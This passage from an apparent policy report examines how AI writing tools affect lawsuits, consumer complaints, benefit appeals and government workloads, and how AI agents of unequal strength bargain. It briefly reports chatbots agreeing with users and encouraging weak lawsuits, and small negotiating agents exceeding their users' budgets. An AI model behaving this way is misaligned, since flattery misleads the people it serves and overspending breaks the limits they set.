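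Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that other causes could explain the rise equally well. One possible cause is financial hardship, since American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025 and people who cannot pay their credit card bills cannot pay a lawyer either. The response says that self-represented filings also rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, after a financial crisis and long before chatbots. However, it wrongly describes all 1,600 sampled complaints as self-represented.

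Another cause is that federal agencies have pulled back from suing on the public's behalf. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's civil rights division had lost about 70% of its lawyers. People who might have relied on these agencies had to go to court themselves.

Debt problems would be expected to produce more defendants without lawyers, because people who fall behind on debts mostly get sued. But Shah and Levy found that the number of self-represented defendants fell from 4,650 to 3,896 a year, while the number of self-represented plaintiffs almost doubled, from 19,705 to 39,167. Hardship could still have left more plaintiffs unable to pay a lawyer. Enforcement cuts fit the rise in plaintiffs better, and they fit the growth in civil rights cases. They may explain part of the jump in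 2025, but the self-represented share had already reached 14.5% in the 2024 financial year, which ended before the change of government.

Georgetown Law also distrusts detection software, which can miss reworded AI text and can mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI text. Missed AI text would make Shah and Levy's figures too low. False alarms seem to have mattered little here, since the software wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints.

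AI probably accounts for much of the rise in filings, but a person who now drafts with ChatGPT might have sued anyway. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that nobody has been able to show whether AI is producing lawsuits that would not otherwise have come to court.

### What happened to the cases

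When filing gets easier, people are likely to bring weaker cases that were not worth the trouble before. Shah and Levy looked for this in cases that ended within 180 days. They left out cases filed less than 180 days before their data ended, because the recent figures would otherwise include only the cases that ended fastest.

| How self-represented cases ended | Before AI | Since AI |
|---|---|---|
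| A judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | about 20% | 23% |
| The self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| The self-represented side won | under 1% | under 1% |

Shah and Levy conclude that the quality of cases has not detectably changed. Georgetown Law is more hopeful about the same figures because people lost less often and settled more often. The numbers of settlements and dismissals changed more than their shares of cases did. Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, and dismissals from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. If most settlements give the plaintiff something, many more people without lawyers are getting something from the courts, though the data do not show how much.

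Cohen-Sasson instead compared complaints that seem to have been written with AI's help to others from the same period. The court does not record who used AI, so Cohen-Sasson searched 12,842 self-represented complaints, most of them linked to court records of the outcome, for three features of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that AI systems use unusually often, and a varied vocabulary. Cohen-Sasson ranked each complaint on each feature and flagged those whose three ranks averaged above the 75th percentile. Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT, so the estimate of AI use counts only the increase since then, which is 13.9% of complaints that plaintiffs wrote freely rather than on a court's standard form.

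The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others. They were also more likely to come from plaintiffs whose names had not appeared in the sample before (79.4%, compared with 70.2% of the others), so habitual litigants filing more does not fully explain the rise.

But the flagged complaints did worse in court. Among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. Flagged cases also ended more often before the defendant answered (47.8% against 39.0%). Among cases that reached a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged ones (about 3 of 47) and 8.4% of the others (about 28 of 333). These numbers are far too small to tell whether AI changed anyone's chance of winning.

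Cohen-Sasson suggests several reasons for the dismissals. A federal complaint must state facts that make the claim plausible, and a chatbot is better at producing citations than at finding out what happened to the plaintiff. AI also makes it easy to file a case that a tired person would once have abandoned. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, whereas a lawyer might have advised against suing. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

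Timing may also explain part of the gap in dismissals. AI-written complaints have become more common each year, so the flagged ones are newer on average. Recent cases that have already ended must have ended quickly, and quick endings are often dismissals. Shah and Levy's 180-day rule avoids this problem, but Cohen-Sasson's comparison covers all cases that have ended, however recent. The method also flags mainly people who pasted in AI text with little editing. Those who used a chatbot to check their reasoning and then wrote in their own words count as non-users.

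The two studies are compatible. Flagged complaints made up about a sixth of the ended cases that Cohen-Sasson compared, so a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher among them would raise the overall rate by little more than one point, well within the small rise that Shah and Levy found.

Neither result answers the optimists' question, because a success rate mixes the effect of better writing with a change in who files. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people sue without lawyers and 10 win. AI brings in another 100 people with weaker cases, and 4 of them win. The win rate falls from 10% to 7%, although nobody is worse off and four people have won who would never have sued. Now suppose instead that AI raises the number of wins among the original 100 from 10 to 13, but only 1 newcomer wins. The court's figures would be the same in both examples, even though AI helped the original plaintiffs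 only in the second.

Individual cases point both ways. Nan Zhong, a software manager at Google, sued four universities for rejecting his son. About 80 lawyers and organisations had declined or failed to take the case. He told Law360 Pulse that AI was "a game changer" for someone who speaks English as a second language, and he has partly defeated one attempt to dismiss a suit. James Tyminski, a lawyer for defendants in Ohio, described a woman who filed five or six very long complaints, apparently with AI. The court struck out most of them and then ended her case. Tyminski, who was on the other side, thought she would have recovered something with a lawyer.

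### Complaints about banks and credit bureaus

The CFPB passes consumers' complaints to the company they are about, which normally has 15 days to reply. The company reports whether it paid money, gave some other remedy such as correcting a record, or only sent an explanation. No judge decides who was right, so a well-written letter could make more difference than in court. Many complaints are about wrong entries in the borrowing records that credit bureaus keep and lenders check.

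Before chatbots, poorer and African American areas sent in as many complaints as other areas, but theirs were 30% less likely to end in a payment, according to Charlotte Haendler and Rawley Heimer's *The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance*. Public Citizen's *Study finds the average successful complaint to the CFPB complaint database yields payout* covers nearly two million complaints, with an average payout of $1,470 for the successful ones. It reports that people with higher incomes and more education were more likely to ask explicitly for a refund and to attach evidence. A chatbot can easily tell someone to ask for a refund, but it can't supply evidence the person no longer has, such as a receipt they threw away.

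Less-educated areas took up AI slightly faster. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, analysed 687,241 complaints and estimated that AI had helped write about 18% of the text by August 2024. The share was 19.9% in areas with fewer graduates than the state median and 17.4% in areas with more, although educated people usually adopt new technology first. The gap between highly urban areas (18.2%) and other areas (10.9%) was larger. These are averages for areas, so they do not show that the people using AI had little education.

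*The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) examines what complaints achieved, which Liang and colleagues did not do. It covers 1,134,512 complaints from March 2015 to March 2024. After ChatGPT's release, companies gave some kind of relief in 49.3% of the complaints probably written by AI and 39.9% of those probably written by a person.

People who use AI may differ from those who don't, so Shin and colleagues used two facts about the complainant's postal area that should affect whether a person used AI but not how a company treated the complaint: the share of homes with internet access and the share of residents who speak another language at home. Both predicted AI use but, as the method requires, neither predicted relief before ChatGPT existed. They estimate that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, plus or minus two points. The estimate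 also suggests that the people who turned to AI would otherwise have done worse than average, which is the strongest support so far for the idea that AI narrows the gap.

Three experiments with 1,010 people then tested whether better writing makes people more willing to compensate someone who complains. Each person rated several different complaints from 1 to 7 on how likely they would be to compensate the writer. The complaints were drawn at random from a mix of real ones and versions that ChatGPT had made clearer, better organised or more professional without changing the facts. The edited versions scored about 0.3 points higher in the first two experiments and 0.17 points higher in the third, where both versions were equally long. Complaints that had won money in reality scored about 0.5 points higher than those that had not, so better writing alone raised scores by between a third and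 three-fifths of that difference.

The experiments are convincing on the effect of style, though the raters were only imagining themselves in the job. The estimate from real complaints is less secure because it counts any relief, including a corrected record, and comes from a period when fewer than one complaint in ten looked AI-written. An advantage that comes from standing out may shrink as everyone's letters improve. Credit bureaus' software already rejects batches of complaints that share phrases, and Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) notes that this is a difficulty for consumers who draft with ChatGPT.

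#### Credit-repair firms

A bigger difficulty is that consumers do not write all the complaints. Credit-repair firms charge people to remove bad entries from their credit records, and the Bureau says many use its complaint process as a business tool. It also blames social media influencers, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*.

Complaint volumes support the Bureau's view that something unusual is happening with credit records. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 1.66 million complaints in 2023, 3.19 million in 2024 and 6.64 million in 2025. In 2025, 5.81 million complaints were about credit reporting, about 37 times as many as in 2019. All other complaints came to about 830,000, roughly four times as many as in 2019. Ordinary people with chatbots would presumably complain more about every kind of product, so the fourfold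 rise is probably a better guide to how much more they are complaining, although AI need not explain all of that rise either.

The kind of relief also differs by type of complaint. Companies reported paying $104.8 million in response to complaints in 2025. Complaints about credit reporting were 88% of the total but brought only $2.1 million, or 2% of the money. When they succeed, they nearly always lead to a change in a record, which may be valuable to someone who needs a mortgage but could also be the removal of a true entry.

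The Bureau says that AI lets "bad actors" flood the system, but its evidence is only that the two coincided in time, and it gives no count. Companies sent back 469,800 complaints as suspected fraud and 63,200 as the work of unauthorised third parties, together about 9% of the complaints the Bureau passed on. A single credit bureau, which has an interest in calling complaints fraudulent, accounted for over 90% of the fraud reports. Consumer advocates also distrust the Bureau's motives. In a statement from the National Association of Consumer Advocates, Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center accused the Bureau of trying to stifle complaints.

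Shin and colleagues could not tell consumers from firms because the public data do not identify complainants over time. If credit-repair firms adopted AI early and looked for customers in areas with many immigrants or few graduates, their complaints could produce some of the pattern that looks like disadvantaged people using AI to help themselves. Comparing complaints about similar products and issues reduces this problem but does not remove it, since a firm and a consumer can complain about the same issue.

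The firm's customers may still gain, as some clients of kiosk operators do, but they do so through a broker who takes a fee and learns from every complaint. Credit-repair firms have less reason to file complaints about bank accounts and credit cards, so analyzing those complaints separately would help show how much consumers gain on their own.

### Trials of AI advice

Complaints and lawsuits show only what people chose to do with AI. A trial that assigns AI at random is a better test of whether it helps them, and the most useful one so far involved small businesses. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an assistant built on GPT-4 that offered business advice. The 640 participants ran farms, restaurants, clothing shops and internet cafés, according to Columbia Business School.

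On average, the assistant made no detectable difference to revenue or profit. But entrepreneurs who had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with it, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they chose to act on different parts of it.

This is evidence against the optimists, and it seems to conflict with Shin and colleagues' findings, but the tasks were different. A complaint needs one good letter about something that has already happened, and AI can write the whole letter. Running a shop takes many decisions, and the owner has to judge which suggestions suit the shop. If this difference explains the results, AI should help weaker claimants most with simple forms and complaints, and least with long disputes, in which they have to decide whether to settle, what to prove and when to give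 up. The court results fit this prediction but are too uncertain to confirm it.

People may also be too willing to trust the advice. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) reports an experiment in which British adults said they were more willing to act on legal advice about traffic, planning and property when it came from an AI than when it came from a lawyer. That willingness is useful if the advice is right, but in Kenya the weaker businesses apparently acted on the parts that were wrong.

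There is much less evidence on public services themselves. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of food stamp offices, cites a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped caseworkers answer factual questions when its own answers were accurate. The trial tested caseworkers, so it is weak evidence about people who apply without one. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) reports interviews with ten people who had been refused food stamps at least once and tried an AI assistant. Nine of the ten had a university degree, and on average they rated their own digital skills 4 out of 5, so they are unlikely to represent the applicants who struggle most.

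In the Czech Republic, 1,252 people put 3,847 legal questions to GPT-4 through Frank Bold, a group that offers paid and free legal services. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025) analyses the questions, which show that people will bring legal problems to a chatbot. The paper does not track what happened to their cases.

### A study that would settle it

A good trial would start with people who already have a decision to challenge, such as everyone an agency refused a disability benefit in a given month. Researchers would randomly assign them to three groups. One would get the usual refusal letter, one would also get an AI assistant that could read the file and draft an appeal, and one would get a human adviser. Lauterwasser plans a trial comparing AI with human helpers, but it concerns enrolment in benefits rather than appeals.

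The researchers would then have to follow everyone, including people who never appealed, and measure how much money each person had received a year later. Counting money per person avoids the problem with win rates, because a newcomer who wins adds to the total and one who loses does not reduce it. They would compare the results by education and by whether people had appealed before. Experts who did not know which group a person was in would also read a sample of the appeals, to judge whether AI had brought out good cases or made poor ones more persuasive.

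The trial would need to be large. Suppose that 30% of people who appeal alone succeed, as in the British tribunals that Hazel and Yvette Genn studied, and that AI raises this to 35%. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is 16 × p(1 − p) / d², where p is the average success rate and d is the difference to detect. With p at 0.325 and d at 0.05, that is about 1,400 people in each group. If only half of those offered the assistant used it, the difference would shrink to 2.5 points and each group would need about 5,500 people. Measuring the effect separately for people with little schooling would require even more.

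Shin and colleagues suggest that the CFPB build a writing assistant into its complaint form. If the Bureau first offered it to a random half of complainants, it could learn within months whether the assistant helps people win their complaints or only file them. It could also check whether credit-repair firms were among the users.

Neither design would work for disputes over land, where one person's success can be another's loss. Researchers would have to offer the assistant to every household in some villages and to none in others, and then find out what both sisters and brothers inherited.

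## How do agencies respond to a surge of AI-written requests?

The lasting effect of making appeals easier to write with AI depends a great deal on how agencies respond. A trial of AI-written appeals would measure how people do under the rules in force during the trial. An agency that receives far more appeals may change those rules, and people who gained from using a chatbot under the old rules could then lose out.

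Schmitz and colleagues call it "agentic flooding" when AI agents increase the number or complexity of requests to a government service enough to strain it substantially. They count ordinary chatbots as agents, since most can now use tools such as web search. Flooding can therefore include letters that people ask a chatbot to write and then send to the council themselves.

### Finding 84 cases

Schmitz and colleagues studied the same 13 areas of government, such as health, tax and the courts, in 12 countries, including Brazil, Estonia and Japan. For each area in each country, an AI model searched the web and listed services that AI use might be straining. This gave 2,288 candidates, and the first author dropped 78. A cheaper model then gathered evidence on each remaining service and the first model reviewed the results, for up to five rounds. The first author made the final decision on every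 case.

A case had to meet three conditions:

- AI could plausibly make requests to that service easier in a specific way, for instance by writing a complaint that people can submit online.
- Official statements or another good source showed a change in demand that fitted this explanation.
- The government, or a reputable outside source such as an established newspaper, attributed the change to AI.

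Fewer than one candidate in 20 met all three criteria, which left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Courts and legal services had the most (19), followed by complaints to regulators (10) and benefits (9). Officials linked the change to AI in 58 cases, and only outsiders did in the other 26.

Schmitz and colleagues say that their method can't show how common flooding is or how much of it AI causes. Only 25 of the cases include yearly figures, some of which began rising before ChatGPT came out. No second person coded the cases independently. The researchers argue that any other explanation would require officials in many countries to independently make the same mistake. But officials could share a mistake because they read the same news and find it more comfortable to blame chatbots than understaffing or bad decisions. The dataset is good evidence that many officials think AI is adding to their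 work, but weaker evidence that it is.

In 87% of the cases, a chatbot wrote legal-sounding text and a person did the rest by hand. That is partly because chatbots that write well are free, and most of these services accept text of any length. The share may also be high because officials can recognise a chatbot's prose, while a form filled in by an AI agent looks like any other. If agents are already sending in thousands of forms, a count that relies on officials noticing AI could easily miss them.

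### Germany's social courts

German social courts review decisions about benefits, from parental allowance to wheelchairs. Claimants rarely pay and do not need a lawyer. Schmitz and colleagues think such services are most at risk of a surge in AI-written claims, because a successful claim is worth a lot and the difficulty of writing one used to limit how many people filed.

According to one source, some courts attribute a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 largely to AI. *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), a press release by the judges' association Neue Richter*innenvereinigung, cites the same magazine article as that source but gives the 55% as the rise in urgent applications in one state, North Rhine-Westphalia. An urgent application asks a judge to order temporary payments while the main dispute is still open.

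Ordinary claims in North Rhine-Westphalia's social courts rose by only 9.3%, to 66,308, about a quarter fewer than in 2018, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026). The national pattern is similar, with ordinary claims up 10% in 2025 and urgent applications up 47%, according to a judges' journal survey reported in Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026).

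Urgent applications may be delaying ordinary cases, because judges have to deal with them first and many now run to 20 pages or more. In 2025 the courts in North Rhine-Westphalia finished about 3,300 fewer ordinary cases than in 2024, which accounts for nearly all of the growth in their backlog. If the urgent applications caused this, people who didn't use AI are waiting longer because others did. But Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* reports that cases there took less time on average than in 2024, even though urgent applications rose by 53.2%, probably in large part because of AI.

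Growth has since accelerated. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) quotes a joint statement by two claimants' groups and a lawyers' association. Between January and July 2026, urgent applications against job centres, the offices that pay basic income support, were 125% higher than a year earlier. Objections, which go to the job centre itself, rose by 31%, and ordinary claims by 19%. In August, the president of the Federal Social Court warned in an interview that AI-driven urgent cases could block the courts (Rath, 2026, *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*).

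Nobody counts AI-written filings, so AI's share of the rise is unknown. Germany's federal government told parliament that it had no concrete findings of a current increase in such filings, though the question concerned courts other than the social courts. The claimants' groups say that job centres have begun to decide more harshly, which would also send more people to court. But harsher decisions would not make applications longer, so it seems likely that both AI and harsher decisions are contributing to the rise.

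According to the judges' association, chatbots often fail to mention that a person must register as unemployed before claiming unemployment benefit. Some advise filing an urgent application with the court before the person has asked the job centre for money. When the judge asks for documents, some applicants ignore the request because they are only passing on what the chatbot writes. The association accepts that chatbots can help people who struggle to describe their situation in German.

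### Information requests and council complaints

The Australian government has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, which people use to obtain official documents, citing a surge in AI-generated requests. *The Guardian* reported in 2025 that opposition politicians called the changes undemocratic. RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* says that the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, reported 40% more cases in 2024–25 than in 2023–24 and named generative AI as one of the causes.

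In Britain, reports of a surge come mainly from local government. TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* reported in November 2026 that councils and caseworkers were receiving more and longer complaints with no extra budget. Staff at Newport City Council in Wales described a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints that is "only growing" (Thomas, 2026, *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*).

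Ceredigion, another Welsh council, changed its complaints policy in October 2026. *Ceredigion council warns of misleading AI-generated complaints* (Wallace, 2026) reports that some complaints cited English laws that do not apply in Wales. The council now advises people to check what a chatbot has written before sending it. In the same overhaul, it extended its deadline for acknowledging information requests from two working days to five, but its stated reason was the large number of requests about the same high-profile issue. Wallace gives no count of AI-written complaints, only the council's statement that "many complainants" use AI.

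### What governments have done so far

The government responded explicitly to the surge in just over half of the 84 cases, often only with guidance on using AI. Schmitz and colleagues sorted the firmer responses into groups.

| Response | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools for the agency's staff | 21 | Software in Britain that sorts public comments by sentiment; better detection of AI-made medical certificates in Brazil |
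| Friction | 14 | Blocking comments from certain internet addresses in Japan; stopping Dutch firms from collecting fees on some objections to property valuations |
| Small redesigns | 13 | A South Korean service that checks whether the case numbers in a filing are real |

AI tools are therefore the most common of these responses so far, but nearly all of them handle a single step, such as sorting or checking. They suit long filings, since a program can summarise 300 pages much faster than a clerk. In *KI-Einsatz im Zivilprozess effektiv gestalten* (Justizministerkonferenz, June 2026), Germany's state justice ministers backed AI for civil cases that orders the two sides' arguments and sets them side by side, especially where thousands of similar cases arrive together. In many countries the law limits how far software may make the decision itself.

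Schmitz and colleagues describe the responses so far as apparently effective and cite Australia's fees as one example. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that Australia has only considered the fees and that they did not measure whether any response worked. They base their confidence mostly on earlier surges, such as mass campaigns of identical comments, which governments got through by adding obstacles.

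### Why friction comes first

In the cases counted so far, agencies have used AI tools more often than any other response, but adding friction for requesters is quicker. An agency can raise a fee wherever it already takes payments, and it can close an email address in an afternoon. A redesign requires several agencies to cooperate and often a new law, and none of the 13 redesigns was a broad reform. By the time an agency notices a surge, only the quick measures are available.

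Friction also looks better than hiring on an agency's books. The cost of new staff appears in its budget, but the people deterred by a fee do not appear in its figures, and its backlog gets shorter.

In November 2026, German justice ministers called for measures against AI-written urgent applications, possibly a "protective fee", the newspaper taz reported. Their resolutions are not binding, but the federal justice ministry often follows them (Schebitz, *Justizministerkonferenz 2026*, 2026). Saxony's justice minister is considering a fee for claims after the state's courts received filings of up to 300 pages, according to Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026).

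Whether a fee separates good applications from bad ones depends on how it is designed. If a court charges €50 and refunds it to anyone who wins, a person with a 70% chance of winning loses €15 on average, while a person with a 10% chance loses €45. This seems like a good filter, since it costs the weaker applicant three times as much.

But the fee works only if both people know their chances and have €50. A chatbot that tends to agree with its user may tell both that they will win. Someone whose job centre has stopped paying may not have €50 this week, even with a strong case. The court could waive the fee for poor people, but most people in dispute with a job centre are poor, so either nearly everyone would get the waiver or applying for it would mean filling in another form. Schmitz and colleagues point out that many jurisdictions forbid fees for welfare applications.

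Fees and limits on the number of requests also do little about length. Requests became longer or more complicated in 76 of the 84 cases and more numerous in 50. In 34 cases, or two in five, they became longer or more complicated without becoming more numerous. An agency that accepted fewer requests in those cases would still have to read 300 pages from each person who got through. A page limit would work better there, and it would not be hard on anyone with a clear case.

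### Identity checks and a cap per person

Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments build digital identity into their most exposed services so they can limit each person's requests automatically. The person logs in with a state-verified identity, and the system checks how many requests that identity has made in the past year. It accepts the request if the number is below the cap, and otherwise refuses it or puts it at the back of the queue.

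The cap depends on the identity check, because people can easily get a new email or internet address but few can get a second verified identity. Under a cap of two requests a year, someone running hundreds of AI agents can still make only two. The login can also fill in details the state already holds, so honest applicants have less to do than before. More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity, though its quality varies a lot.

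Knowing who a sender is does not by itself limit how much they send. *Mein Justizpostfach* (beck-aktuell, 2026) reports that one man sent more than 180,000 pages through Germany's official mailbox for secure messages from citizens to the courts, until a Berlin court put a stop to it. The headline describes 800 pages a day as excessive.

A cap on requests per person hardly limits claims firms, because each client has a separate allowance. At two requests per client, a firm with 1,000 clients could still file 2,000. Whether that is a gap in the system depends on whether the clients have good claims.

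Identity checks shut out people who cannot prove who they are, such as those whom Belgian municipalities delete from the population register and families in Jharkhand whose ration cards had no linked identity number. A cap on requests is hardest on people with several real problems, such as a disabled person who claims three benefits or someone who needs three appeals because an agency wrongly refused them three times. Leaving successful requests out of the count would help. The cap should also apply to the person a request is for, because a cap on whoever types it would stop a charity worker after two clients.

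### Rationing without obstacles

mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* accepts that agencies will sometimes have to ration. The British charity, which runs a website for making information requests, argues that they should choose a criterion that fits the purpose of the service and state it openly. Otherwise they will favour people with more resources without ever having decided to.

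Agencies could decide which requests to handle first by public benefit, as Britain's information regulator, the ICO, already does with complaints about information requests. This makes sense when a journalist's request about hospital safety competes with someone's tenth request about a parking fine. It is harder to apply to a case like the one at Marakkanam, where a Dalit group asked for old forest maps to challenge a man's claim to three acres, because an official in a hurry could mistake that for a private quarrel.

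Agencies could also award some benefits by lottery. The British Academy, which funds research, scores applications and then chooses partly at random among those above a cutoff. If there are 300 applications for 40 grants and assessors judge 120 good enough, each of the 120 has a one-in-three chance. A better AI agent gives no advantage above the cutoff, and assessors no longer have to invent reasons for preferring the fortieth application to the forty-first. A better agent can still help an application reach the cutoff, so its advantage shrinks but doesn't disappear. Lotteries suit only benefits that nobody has a right to, so a court could not use one to decide who gets rent money.

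Agencies can also let one request serve many people. Requests made through mySociety's website WhatDoTheyKnow are public, so the next person with the same question can read the answer instead of asking again. Extra requests therefore offset some of the work they create. Ceredigion could deal with a hundred requests about the same issue by publishing one answer. The same applies to some private disputes, such as the Robodebt cases, if tribunals publish their decisions.

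mySociety suggests something similar for members of parliament, whose offices help constituents with individual problems. If casework grows, their staff could record what people complain about and press for a change that fixes the problem for everyone. Counting matters here, because an office that answers each letter separately may not notice that 200 of them concern the same form.

None of this helps much where one person's success is another's failure, as in disputes over planning permission. When a go-kart track in Sydney risked losing its lease in 2026, its supporters used AI to send the city council 3,682 submissions. The previous record was 800. The submissions averaged under 100 words, and staff could read all 345,000 words in about 23 hours at an ordinary pace, not the 45 days the operator boasted they would need. Most of the work must be in logging and assessing the submissions.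 If every campaign can do this, the council will no longer be able to judge from the number of submissions how many people care.

RadicalxChange, an advocacy group, wants public offices to use software that groups similar opinions and looks for positions that otherwise opposed groups share. Ten thousand identical letters would then count as one view. To cheat, someone would have to invent many people who disagree about everything else, which is harder but still possible with AI. The method is also meant for opinions and would not suit benefit claims, because a claim is no weaker when 10,000 other people have made the same one.

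Neue Richter*innenvereinigung proposes an assisted online route for urgent applications and ordinary claims in the social courts, building on pilot projects in the civil courts. This seems to suit the problem better than a fee, because a good form could catch the mistakes the judges describe by asking whether the person has applied to the job centre and registered as unemployed. It could also limit the space for free text. The main disadvantage of the online route is that somebody has to build it, while a fee needs only a change to the rules.

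### When the new claimants are entitled

A surge can also mean that people are finally claiming what they were already legally entitled to. According to the statement Sell quotes, there were about half a million objections to German job centre decisions in 2025, and between a quarter and a third of those completed led to a full or partial correction. If that rate held for all half a million, roughly 125,000 to 165,000 decisions would be corrected. In 51% of the successful objections, the decisive reason was an error or omission by the job centre. About a third of completed court cases also ended in a correction. The groups behind the statement support claimants, but even if their figures are somewhat too high, a fee would put off many people with good cases.

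These figures cover everyone who objected or sued, including people who would have done so without AI. Separate figures for people who acted only because of AI would be more useful, but they are scarce. In Saxony, claimants won 21.2% of the cases that judges decided in 2025, down from 23.4% in 2024 and 26.3% in 2022, according to Medienservice Sachsen, the state's press service. The decline could mean that weaker cases are arriving. But the rate excludes 1,403 cases that the authority conceded before judgment, as well as urgent applications, which account for most of the growth.

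Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI has raised German claimants' chance of success. But if that chance has stayed the same, more claims mean more people getting money that the agency had wrongly refused. For claimants, the surge would then be a success, and the strain on the courts would come from correcting mistakes that used to go unchallenged.

That cost is a problem for governments whose budgets assumed that many people would never claim. Schmitz and colleagues note that some governments knowingly tolerate burdens that reduce take-up, and that some maintain them deliberately. Cutting payments or narrowing eligibility usually requires a vote in parliament, where the people affected can see who is responsible. A fee or a compulsory appointment can save about as much money while attracting far less attention.

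Before introducing a fee, Germany's courts could find out what kind of surge they have by recording how urgent applications end, separately for first-time applicants, and how often the job centre pays once a judge asks about the case. If first-time applicants win about as often as others, the courts need more judges and the job centres need to make fewer mistakes. If first-time applicants nearly always lose because they never asked the job centre for money, a better form would help them more than a fee would.

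## Whose AI is better, and who controls it?

A better form can help someone who forgot to register as unemployed, because nobody is arguing against them, but in a land dispute or a debt suit the opponent can use AI too. Pessimists expect the side with the better AI agent, or with more agents, to win. People may also have less control over their agents than they think, because the company, agency or charity that runs an agent decides what it can do and what it tells its users.

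### Agents of unequal strength

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran a week-long market in its San Francisco office, in which AI agents traded its employees' belongings. Each of the 69 volunteers got $100 to spend and told a chatbot what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then haggled without consulting the volunteers. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

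Anthropic secretly ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. The median price was $12, and for the same item, an Opus agent earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

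People with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. These were colleagues trading small items, and Anthropic sells both models. But few people could tell from a single price what a better agent would have got them.

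The same pattern holds for larger sums. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had AI agents bargain over real cars, electronics and houses in simulated sales. Buyers with a weak agent paid 1% to 2% more than buyers whose agent matched the seller's, and sellers with a weak agent earned 7% to 14% less. The weakest agents also broke their instructions more often. One small model exceeded its user's budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for the strong model. All these models are now old, so the gaps may have changed in size.

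Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested nine newer models in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. One side lost money in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, 0.6% between mid-range ones and none between the strongest. Within one company's range, the better model also got a larger share of the gains, but this was often not true across companies. The top model from Alibaba's Qwen family kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models, the worst result of any top model. Someone who pays for a more capable agent may therefore not get one that bargains better.

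### How much is a claim like a bargain?

Skill at haggling decides who gains from the sale of a second-hand bike because the bike has no correct price. A more persuasive agent should not change the result of a pension claim if the rule is clear and the facts are known, because the claim then has a correct answer. These experiments are therefore a better guide to what might happen when a developer's agent offers to buy Ravi's share of his father's land than to what happens when he applies for a pension.

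Many disputes fall between the two, because there is a rule but people disagree about how it applies. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, took 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales on which the judges had disagreed. Four AI models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 versions of AI judge decided the cases. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. The best advocate beat the worst between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

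Part of the advantage came from having better arguments. In all eight comparisons, a model that had seen the arguments from the real case beat the same model without them, though usually by a small margin. Some of the rest was arbitrary, since in one test swapping the order of the two sides changed the result in 11% to 58% of trials.

Another of their tests is closer to a benefit claim, where often only the claimant argues. The AI judge first decided a case from the facts alone, then received one argument for the side it had ruled against. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision in 7% to 11% of cases, depending on how long it could reason, and GPT-5.1 in 17% to 19%. One version of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, changed its decision in 93%. If an agency buys a decision system that is easy to persuade, the quality of a claimant's agent will matter much more.

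Suttle and Lillis deliberately chose hard cases. They expected good judges to get easy ones right whatever the advocates wrote, but they did not test this. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), which repeated experiments designed for human judges, gives their expectation some support. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in all their decisions, and sympathy for one side did not sway any of the seven models compared. But Llama 4 Scout followed the law only half the time.

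Suppose, with invented numbers, that one side has a better agent in 1,000 disputes, 100 of them hard. If the better agent matters only in the hard cases and wins 65 of them instead of 50, it changes 15 of the 1,000 results. That is a small number, but the people affected would not be a random sample. Cases become hard when documents are missing or a family's situation does not fit the form, and people in those situations already do worst when records go online.

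### Debt suits by the thousand

The number of agents could matter more than their quality when one side brings thousands of cases. American debt collection is a useful precedent, because companies were suing in bulk long before chatbots. Many are debt buyers, which buy overdue credit card and medical accounts cheaply and sue the people who owe the money.

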